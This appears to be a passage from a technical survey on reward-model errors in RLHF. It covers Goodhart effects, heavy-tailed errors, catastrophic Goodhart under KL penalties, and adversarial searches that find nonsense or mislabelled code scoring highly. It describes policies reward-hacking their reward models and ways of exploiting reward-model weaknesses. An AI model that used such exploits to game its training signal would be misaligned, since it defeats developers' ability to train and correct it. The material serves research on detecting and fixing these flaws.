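Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that it scores the worst 1% above all the others. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 samples then works almost as well as it would with a perfect reward model, because the 10 usually include none of that 1%. Among 1,000 samples, at least one almost certainly comes from the worst 1%, so one of those bad responses gets picked.

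For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a formula that shows the same effect. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model hands out the same set of numbers in a different order. Let g(u) be the true quality of the response that scores u. The best policy for penalty strength β then has an average quality of

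∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The KL divergence depends only on β, so the reward model's mistakes change what the policy gains but not the KL penalty. The factor e^(u/β) puts most of the weight on the highest scores. At β = 0.1, 63% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores, and less than 1% come from the bottom half.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that optimising against a reward model soon comes close to the best attainable quality if the model orders the best 10% of responses correctly, even if it misorders all the others. Mistakes at the top are therefore the most harmful, but the ones they consider are fairly mild because they only confuse excellent responses with good ones. If a reward model reverses the order within the top tenth, even unlimited optimisation ends at the 90th percentile. Optimisation produces nonsense only when the reward model ranks some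 of the worst responses at the top, as in the table.

### Independent errors and heavy tails

In the table, the errors depend on quality because only the worst responses get undeserved points. As explained earlier, errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality can't make quality fall as the score rises. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore involve errors that aren't normally distributed or that depend on quality.

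The most important part of the distribution is its tail, the probabilities of very large values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero. A normal distribution is light-tailed. When quality is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total score almost always comes from a huge error, because a huge error is much more likely than very high quality.

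El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine whether scores and quality remain correlated among the highest-scoring options. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the correlation over all options is 0.99 and errors are normally distributed, their rule of thumb is that selection becomes risky at around the top one in 50 billion. With the same correlation but thick-tailed errors and bounded quality, selecting fewer than about the top 14% can already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A high correlation on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence about the highest-scoring ones unless one also knows something about the tail of the error distribution.

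Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty helps. They prove that if the scores of the original policy's responses have a heavy-tailed distribution, there is another policy with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, pick a high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. These responses add about c points or more to the average, whatever t is. If q is their original probability, the cost is roughly

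(c/t) · log[(c/t)/q].

With a heavy tail, −log q grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises. Take c = 10, and suppose q, the chance of a score above t, is 1/t³. The KL divergence is then about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With a light tail, such as q = e^(−t), it would be about 10 nats at both values of t.

The new policy behaves like the old one almost all the time, so its true quality hardly changes while its average score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce one. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise indefinitely.

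Two experiments with artificial errors support this. In the first, the researchers drew quality and error at random and picked the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. When the error was normally distributed, the quality of the chosen sample rose steadily as the number of samples grew. With most of the heavy-tailed errors, it peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined, and with the heaviest it never rose much. In the second, they used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a low target. Midway through, the text was still reasonable but used "the" a little too often. Later the policy wrote little else, and the reward passed one billion. The researchers note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

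### What a KL penalty can exclude

A reward model's errors don't need a heavy tail for a KL penalty to let nonsense through. Suppose the original policy would write some particular response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. A new policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. If α is the new probability and q the old one, the divergence is

α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − q)].

The first term is 0.01 × log(10³⁸), or 0.875, and the second is −0.010. The total is about 0.87 nats, less than the divergence of best-of-10 sampling. Branwen's music runs had a target of 6 nats at first and 25 later, both many times larger than this total. The total is small even though the probability has risen by a factor of 10³⁸, because the divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, multiplied by 0.01. Writing the response every time would give a divergence of 92 nats.

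How often the best policy writes the response depends on how far the response's score is above the others. If all other responses score the same and β is 0.04, the value in *A Long Way to Go*, a lead of 3.5 points makes the best policy write this response about 1% of the time. With a lead of 4 points, the policy writes practically nothing else, because the lead multiplies the response's odds by e^(4/0.04), or about 3 × 10⁴³. In this case the penalty acts as a threshold, blocking the response almost completely up to a certain lead and hardly at all beyond it.

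A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is not necessarily unusual, since an ordinary reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 40%, is about as improbable. In practice, a policy is protected because it has to generate a response before it can learn to repeat it. Best-of-n would need around 10⁴⁰ samples to find a particular response this improbable. Reinforcement learning can find it sooner, but only if a series of likelier responses with steadily rising scores leads to it.

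Kwa and colleagues looked for such responses in Starling, a real reward model with 7 billion parameters. Their search over 133-token sequences found text that scored only about 1.9 points above the original policy's average and was far less probable than the text in the example above. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by 0.02 points. Selecting ordinary responses with high scores would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

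They also found that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters gave roughly normally distributed scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, as did Starling to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but this result was ambiguous. The researchers conclude that both the scores and the errors are probably light-tailed. This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in its pure form. It can't rule out errors of the kind in the worked example, because a sample of 30,000 would almost certainly not contain a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The researchers also say that a stronger search might find more.

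Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but did not raise its gold reward at any given KL divergence. The effect was the same as stopping training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

### Errors that favour bad responses

If real errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Errors that are independent of quality also can't explain outputs worse than the original policy's, even with heavy tails, because the better of two responses with the same error always scores higher. Branwen's loops were clearly worse than the tunes the untuned model wrote, so the errors must have depended on quality, with bad tunes in particular getting undeserved points.

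Kwa and colleagues give this explanation for the decline, and show with a small example that errors can average zero at every level of quality and still spoil selection. In a variant of their example, the quality of the selected responses falls below average. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores most responses exactly right, but adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when quality is below −1. The overall correlation between scores and quality is 0.78, and there are no heavy tails.

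| Share of responses selected, by score | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Top 18% | 1.2 |
| Top 3% | 1.5 |
| Top 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Top 0.06% | −1.0 |

The reward model is as likely to underrate a bad response as to overrate it, but nobody selects the underrated ones. Few responses are good enough to earn a score above 4, so most that score this high are bad responses that the model has greatly overrated.

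Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show why the shape of the dependence matters. Let quality have variance a, let the error have variance b, and let c be the covariance between them. If the two are jointly normal, the expected quality of responses that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The sum a + c is also the covariance between score and quality over all responses. So in this model, a score that is useful on average remains useful at the extremes, and quality can't rise and then fall. For that to happen, the relation between score and quality would have to change. In their second case, low-quality options tend to have larger errors and the errors have a heavy tail, so quality falls to its lowest possible value as the score increases. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter.

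A change in the data can also break the relation between reward and quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. If the two correlate differently in use than in the preference data, optimisation can move a policy towards responses with a large spurious part and little merit. In one of the paper's examples, the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising for it lowers the share of acceptable outputs. Optimisation itself can cause such a change in the data, because it moves the policy away from the kind of text that people compared.

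### Scoring every one-word answer

A computer can score every possible very short response, so these cases don't require sampling or theory. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced the test with one-word answers described earlier and ran it on ten leading reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The models built on Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000. These tokens include word fragments, computer code and emoji.

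The highest scores mostly went to sensible answers. The Gemma model, which has 2 billion parameters, ranked "Love" highest. It gave "LOVE" 4.56 points and also scored "felicity" and "sonder" highly. A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama model, which has 3 billion parameters, ranked "Freedom" highest and also ranked "LIFE", "CONNECTION" and "imagination" highly.

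The two models differed more in their lowest scores. The Gemma model gave around −9.5 to words for violence, slurs and "Hitler", while most of the Llama model's lowest scores went to scraps of code, such as ".assertFalse" at −11.4. Both also ranked ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in rejected training examples. If so, the models are again scoring a surface pattern instead of quality.

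In all ten reward models, the scores had a longer tail on the high side. "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above the average token, whereas the highest of 256,000 draws from a normal distribution would typically be less than five above. Most of this upper tail consisted of good answers, which a reward model ought to separate clearly from the many bad ones, so a long upper tail is not in itself a sign of error. The high scores for good answers are also good evidence that reward models learn much of their judgement from pretraining, since human comparisons can't have included more than a tiny fraction of these one-token replies.

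Errors did appear among the top-scoring answers when the candidates were harder to judge. Christian and colleagues had the same reward models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia as answers to which one is the greatest ever. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with one another, but only 0.29 with rankings from a website where visitors vote between pairs of such items. More common words also tended to score higher, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were, which suggests that some of the base model's bias towards likely text carries over into the scores.

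Longer answers give a reward model far more chances to make mistakes. There are about 10¹⁰⁸ possible sequences of 20 Gemma tokens, so nobody can score them all. The researchers instead ran an automated search on the 2-billion-parameter model, replacing one token at a time to raise the score. With three tokens, the search found "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which scored 9.05, almost twice the score of the word alone. The longer results were often ungrammatical mixtures of warm words, emoji and formatting marks. One that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" scored 9.68 as an answer to what the best thing is. When the question was about the worst thing ever, a string that includes "This famous response WINS!" scored 7.52.

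These nonsense strings are built from pieces of good answers, such as references to love or remarks that the question is subjective. The reward model evidently responded to these pieces and gave too little weight to how they fitted together. The researchers ran this search on a single, small reward model.

Scores that compare two language models' probabilities have a different weakness, because tiny probabilities can differ by enormous factors. In their later paper on base models, Christian and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward, to see which words one model favoured over the other. The raw ratio could be very large for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They solved this by multiplying the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities.

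### Training a policy to find the errors

A search that changes one token at a time is slow and tends to produce text that no language model would write. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to search instead. Finding bad responses with high scores requires a way to identify the bad ones, which the reward model under test cannot provide, so the researchers used a second reward model. They rewarded the policy for responses that the first reward model scored above its average for ordinary replies and that the second scored as low as possible. The policy started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, so it could already write fluently.

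They first tried this in an artificial setting. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to relabel a public set of comparisons, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the result with different random seeds. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above average while the gold model scored it nearly two standard deviations or more below average. On 128 prompts, the trained policy met this criterion 93% of the time for training prompts and 100% for test prompts. Replacing words with synonyms or rewriting the style of a response never met it. The policy's success rate dropped to 16% when the two reward models carried equal weight in the objective, presumably because the policy could then produce responses that both models scored highly, but to different degrees.

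The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four human judges compared the responses found by the attacks with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced each. An attack counted as successful when the reward model scored the attack's response higher but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary overoptimisation, human judges |
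|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

People judged about 50 responses for each method, so the figures of 83% and 79% have standard errors of more than 5 points. The low figure for Llama 405B against the 70-billion-parameter model probably understates the failures, because a language model acting as judge can also be fooled. The researchers also counted a preference only if it held whichever response came first, which probably lowered the figure further.

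Each of the three reward models had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle. The largest model gave unexpectedly high scores to responses without punctuation. Readers could still follow unpunctuated text, so only the first two kinds of response are clearly nonsense. Training a very large network on many comparisons therefore did not prevent this kind of failure, but the three models differ in too many ways to show whether size reduces it.

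The failures hardly transferred between reward models. Some attacks also worked weakly against the Skywork model, but none transferred from one Nemotron model to the other. This suggests that many errors come from accidents of training rather than from something all reward models share. However, the method exaggerates this point because it searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can't find nonsense that both score highly. It would have missed the drift into lists that Eisenstein and colleagues saw in their ensembles, because the reward models shared that error.

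Bukharin and colleagues also measured when disagreement between reward models is a useful warning. The correlation between disagreement and gold quality was almost zero (−0.05) for ordinary responses from the original policy, but −0.70 for responses from the attacking policy. Very large disagreements therefore usually mean the response is bad, but small disagreements don't indicate quality. Subtracting disagreement from every score during training, as some ensemble methods do, may mostly add noise until the policy reaches unfamiliar text.

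### What ordinary training finds

The attacking policy had a direct incentive to write badly, which ordinary training doesn't give. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also trained policies on a single reward model in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In the artificial setting, only 1% to 3% of the responses met the strict criterion. Many of them were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. With the three large reward models, human judges counted roughly a fifth of such responses as successful attacks, but a response only had to be worse than an ordinary reply to count, not nonsense.

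The researchers took coherent responses to other prompts and gave them to the 8-billion-parameter reward model as answers to the current one. Across 128 prompts, the model never scored them above a proper reply, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Xu and colleagues had left open whether a neat answer to the wrong question can win. For this reward model and ordinary chat prompts, it wins very rarely, if at all. This is far from showing that irrelevant text has no effect on the model's scores, since a policy trained to exploit the same type of network succeeded every time.

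Ordinary training sometimes ends in collapse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed. Apologies are common in ordinary text, so a policy will produce some by chance from the first step, and training can reinforce them immediately. The missing spaces in the summaries of Huang and colleagues were presumably much rarer at the start. The most likely explanation for the difference between these cases and the mild quirks is that some reward models have large errors close to ordinary text, while others have them further away, where only a deliberate search or very long training reaches them.

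### Retraining on what the search found

Each successful attack also provides a training example. Bukharin and colleagues paired the attacking policy's responses with better-than-average ordinary responses to the same prompts, and marked the ordinary ones as preferred. The pairs needed no human labelling because the filter let through only responses with very high disagreement, which are almost always bad. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

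To test whether this helped in practice, the researchers trained policies against 8-billion-parameter reward models with and without the extra pairs. With the retrained reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps, as scored by the judge models. The peak was only slightly higher in the artificial setting, so the main benefit was that quality held up for longer, which matters because a developer without a gold reward can't tell exactly when to stop. The change would have been hard to see on a standard benchmark, since accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

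The whole procedure took 672 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for the usual one. Training the attacking policy twice took 384 of the extra 448 hours, and retraining the reward model took the other 64. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the attacking policy's responses are too alike, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits to one kind of nonsense.

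## Tests on new prompts and altered responses

An adversarial search can prove that a reward model has a weakness, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs on the prompts and responses it normally scores. To measure that, a developer needs comparisons that differ from the training data in a known way.

### Four combinations of prompts and responses

Tests on new prompts should start by splitting the data by prompt, so that all comparisons for one prompt are in either the training set or the test set. A random split by pair can give 89% accuracy to a reward model that has only memorised scores, as the example with rankings of nine responses showed. Near-copies of a prompt should also be in the same set. Testing how well a reward model trained on cookery scores responses about tax law requires keeping tax law out of the training set entirely.

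A split by prompt changes only half of the input. The held-out responses usually come from the same language model as the training responses and share its length, tone and layout. Varying prompts and responses separately gives four test sets:

| | Fresh responses from the model that wrote the training responses | Responses from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Low accuracy here points to memorised responses or labels | A further drop points to dependence on one style of response |
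| New prompts | A further drop points to dependence on particular prompts | Closest to real use, where users bring new prompts and training changes the policy |

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a similar division into four scenarios. Accuracy can only be compared fairly between sets that are about equally hard. If the two responses in each pair are closer in quality in one set, accuracy will be lower there even if the reward model generalises perfectly. A simple way to check difficulty is to measure how often people agree with one another on each set.

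The sets also need to be fairly large. With 1,000 independent comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference in accuracy between two such sets has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. Comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, which makes the true uncertainty larger. To account for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) calculate confidence intervals in *Poolwise* by resampling whole prompts with all their responses.

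Many public benchmarks reuse prompts from older tests. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected new prompts from people, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark was also meant to be harder, so the new prompts explain only part of the difference.

### Translated posts and summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) at Scale AI ran an early test of all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses. They tested OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model on OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries. To make unfamiliar inputs, they machine-translated the English posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time. The results for translated text are averages over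 the three languages.

| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The calibration error measures the gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy. The model's confidence in a choice is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the response it scores higher. The researchers sorted the choices into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more choices.

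Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the posts lowered it by 2.0. If the model was overconfident in every calibration bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 87% for English text, 81% with translated posts and 86% with translated summaries. Confidence would then have hardly changed in the case where accuracy fell most, so a developer monitoring only confidence would have had almost no warning.

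A small drop in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts doesn't necessarily show robustness, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would show no drop. The researchers also changed words at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts were completely random. This suggests that the reward model largely ignored the posts when judging summaries, much as the mathematics models of Xu and colleagues kept most of their value without the question.

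In the experiment with random changes, each word had some probability of being deleted, replaced by a random word or having a random word inserted next to it. At a probability of 25%, one example sentence includes the phrase "this juryman vasty relationship". Accuracy fell faster than confidence when the summaries were lightly garbled. When they were heavily garbled, confidence had fallen too, and calibration was better than on ordinary text. This doesn't show that reward models score nonsense below sensible text, because both summaries in each pair were garbled. A reward model that can't choose between two strings of random words, and has a confidence near 50%, is well calibrated, but it could still score both strings above a sensible summary.

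In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) correctly report the drop from 72.3% to 65.69% but attribute it to replacing words at random, when it came from translating the summaries. This matters because a translated summary still has meaning, while one with many words replaced at random may not.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone. For a pair with scores r₀ and r₁, they calculated an "energy",

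E = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)),

and treated high values as a sign of unfamiliar text. If one picks an unfamiliar pair and a familiar one at random, the unfamiliar pair has the higher energy 73% of the time when only the summaries are translated, 63% when only the post is, and 77% when both are. Guessing would give 50%. With only the summaries translated, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly would misclassify about 71% of the other.

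A more basic fault is that the method would treat a nonsense response with a very high score as especially familiar, because energy is high only when both scores are low. The formula also depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine.

These experiments used one small reward model and one task. The model had trained on data from the same collection, and translation changes the language of a post but not its content, so the results provide little evidence about performance on new subjects. The survey treats a change of subject separately, citing a mathematics reward model that generalised fairly well to physics and chemistry but did worse on psychology and history.

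### Similar prompts with swapped answers

If a reward model can do well on an ordinary test while largely ignoring the prompt, detecting this requires pairs in which only the prompt decides which response is better. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a test, Contrast Instructions, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They paired prompts with similar wording but different answers, such as questions about what RAM and ROM stand for. They used a separate network to measure how similar the prompts were, and kept pairs that were close but not equivalent. The material came from four collections: technical questions, translations, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets.

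Call the prompts A and B and their preferred answers a and b. The test has two parts:

response consistency: r(A, a) > r(A, b)

instruction consistency: r(A, a) > r(B, a)

The researchers trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on comparisons from the same collections. On average, these models passed the response test 53.6% of the time and the instruction test 49.4% of the time; guessing would give 50%. They were 75.6% accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, scored 82.8% on the response test and 81.7% on the instruction test. Perhaps one item in six has no clear answer, but that explains little of the models' low scores on the two tests.

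A reward model that ignored the prompt would prefer the same response, a or b, for both prompts, and would be right for one of them. Its expected score on the response test is therefore 50%. These models scored only slightly higher, which is unsurprising because both responses in each training comparison addressed the same prompt. Training on these comparisons gave the reward models little signal about whether a response addressed its prompt.

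The instruction test is less informative, because it compares scores from two prompts, each of which can have its own arbitrary constant. A result of 49.4% might reflect those constants as well as a failure to match answers with prompts. One can avoid the problem by adding the margins for the two prompts:

D = [r(A, a) − r(A, b)] + [r(B, b) − r(B, a)].

The constants cancel within each bracket. D is zero for a reward model that ignores the prompt and positive for one that, on balance, matches answers to their prompts.

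In practice, the constants, which set the level of a prompt's scores, contain some real information, even in models trained only on comparisons. With each of six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top-scoring 30% of responses from a pool that covered many prompts. When they first subtracted each prompt's average score, calculated from a separate set of responses, the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

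They also replaced the prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The correlation across prompts between average score and average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, depending on the model, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The drop shows that these newer reward models used the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) proposes splitting any score into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt.

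To test how a reward model uses the prompt, the *Poolwise* protocol pairs each response with rewordings of the right prompt and several kinds of wrong prompt: random prompts, the most similar prompts, prompts of matching length, and related requests for something else. If the score drops for random prompts but not for similar ones, it probably depends on whether the topics match, not on whether the response answers the question. This may explain why the chat model that Bukharin and colleagues tested never preferred an answer written for another prompt, while the LLaMA models did so nearly half the time. The reward models also differed, so prompt similarity may not be the whole explanation.

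Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that require little computation. In training, they replaced some responses with versions that used synonyms. When scoring, they averaged a response's score with those of very similar training examples. Together, these remedies raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%, still far below the human level.

They then trained a policy on technical questions, using a reward model that had been trained on examples like those in the test. On 500 questions, people preferred its answers 42.2% of the time and those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model 31.1% of the time. Its answers were more useful, but relevance stayed at about 92% with either reward model. The ordinary reward model's failure on the test therefore did not lead to irrelevant answers here, presumably because the policy already wrote relevant ones and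 training never changed it enough to produce the irrelevant ones that the reward model would have accepted.

### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

Contrast Instructions changes the prompt so that the ranking should reverse. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) instead changed RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking. They tested seven reward models that output scores and three language models that choose between responses. The selected results below show the accuracy of three of the scoring models before and after each change. The starting accuracies vary because some changes apply only to certain items.

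| Change | Skywork, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of prompt and responses | 91%, 92% | 92%, 91% | 79%, 77% |
| A language model paraphrases everything | 91%, 75% | 88%, 80% | 83%, 68% |
| One letter replaced in 30% of words | 91%, 85% | 88%, 78% | 83%, 64% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90%, 59% | 88%, 53% | 83%, 63% |
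| Prompt written in a simple cipher, with an explanation | 91%, 66% | 92%, 68% | 79%, 60% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics problems | 95%, 73% | 94%, 95% | 91%, 71% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93%, 93% | 96%, 94% | 80%, 60% |
| "# bad" after lines of the correct program, "# good" after lines of the faulty one | 93%, 22% | 96%, 56% | 80%, 39% |
| The other program pasted after the end, where it never runs | 93%, 15% | 96%, 39% | 80%, 49% |

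The two rows with comments work well as a controlled experiment. Adding "# bad" to both programs did not affect the 8-billion-parameter model, so the extra text alone wasn't the problem. When the comments labelled the better program "bad" and the worse one "good", the model's accuracy fell to 22%. It must have relied on those words more than on the code.

The mathematics row shows a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading, so a reward model could score points from the format alone. Swapping the formats lowered the two Skywork models' scores by about 20 points but did not lower InternLM2's.

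Other rows need more caution. A paraphrase can repair the defect that made a response worse, or introduce a new one, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Some results will also look significant by chance. The study covers 280 combinations of change and model, and testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 14 false alarms even if no change had any effect. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses it reports. With this correction, drops of one or two points could lose their statistical significance, but drops of 30 or 70 points would not.

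Some changes improved accuracy. One 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after the researchers appended phrases such as "and true is true" to prompts and responses. Such a gain indicates instability as much as a loss would. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original items no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues used paraphrases to train a more stable reward model. They started from ratings instead of comparisons, had a language model paraphrase each response y as ỹ, and minimised the average of

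(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating. The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, controls how strongly. As a control, they trained another model that treated the paraphrases simply as extra rated responses. The table gives accuracy on the original items, then on the altered ones:

| RewardBench category | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty on differences |
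|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 93.0%, 80.8% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 54.1% | 67.5%, 54.6% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 79.8%, 72.6% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 85.2%, 67.0% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, by about half in Chat and Chat Hard. Part of the reduction occurred because the model trained with the penalty was less accurate on the original items. In Safety this explains the whole reduction, since the standard model was more accurate on the altered items too. In the other categories the penalty raised accuracy on altered items by 3 to 4 points and lowered it on the originals by 2 to 4.

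The benefit extended to changes very different from paraphrasing. In one, the prompt includes the good answer followed by an instruction to ignore it, and the drop shrank as α increased. When the new reward model and the standard one each picked the best of 64 responses, a Llama judge preferred the new model's choice in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the figure was still 57% or 58%.

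Since reWordBench mostly applies the same kind of change to both responses, it tests whether their ranking stays the same, not whether nonsense can score higher than a sensible response. The penalty is limited in a similar way because it uses only coherent paraphrases. It keeps the scores of sensible responses close to those of their paraphrases but leaves the scores of incoherent text unchanged.

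### One request answered in four styles

The best response also depends on what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to this. Language models answered each of 1,097 requests in four styles, which differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that this response would suit better than the other three. In one set, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt comes in three phrasings.

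Of 24 models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* did best on pairs, with 69.97%. It picked the right response out of four 49.16% of the time, slightly below the best result on that measure, 49.27%, from a prompted language model with 235 billion parameters. Most of the fall from 70% to 49% is expected when there are four responses to choose from instead of two. If the right response has a small average advantage and every score has independent, normally distributed noise, a model that wins 70% of pairs would pick the right response out of four about 47% of the time.

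Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three phrasings. The Skywork model did so for 58% of prompts. The 235-billion-parameter model, which wrote out a full ranking, did so for only 16%. Random rankings would agree once in 576 times.

Consistency has to be judged together with accuracy, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent but only 50% accurate on pairs and 25% accurate on sets of four. Two models trained with direct preference optimisation partly fit this pattern, with consistency of 56% to 59% and only about 30% accuracy on sets of four.

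Language models wrote all the responses and most of the prompts in RMGAP, and the researchers checked a fifth of the items by hand. A real user with the same request might prefer a different response. All the responses are competent, so a reward model could do very well on RMGAP and still score gibberish highly.

### A nonsense test for a small reward model

Testing for that weakness directly requires pairs in which one response is nonsense. A developer can build them from a few hundred new prompts, each with an answer that a person has checked and found sound. For each prompt, a short program makes the following responses:

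| Nonsense response | How to make it | What a win over the sound answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt repeated | Copy the prompt until it is about as long as the sound answer | Words shared with the prompt earn points |
| Shuffled words | Put the sound answer's words in random order | Vocabulary matters more than word order |
| An answer to another prompt | Use one from an unrelated prompt and one from a similar prompt | The score hardly depends on the prompt |
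| Inserted random tokens | Add them to the middle of the sound answer, at 10%, 25% and 50% of its length | Gibberish costs little, or even earns points |
| A single token | Use a full stop, a colon or a common word | Real content is losing points |
| An empty response | Use only the marker that ends a response | The sound answer scores below saying nothing |

The reward model then scores the sound answers and the nonsense in exactly the format used in training, including the marker at the end of each response. Most reward models compute the score at the last token, so the effect of a missing marker could be mistaken for a failure to distinguish nonsense from a sound answer. The result for each kind of nonsense is the share of prompts on which it scores at least as high as the sound answer. These results are kept separate because an average could hide one kind that always outscores the sound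 answer.

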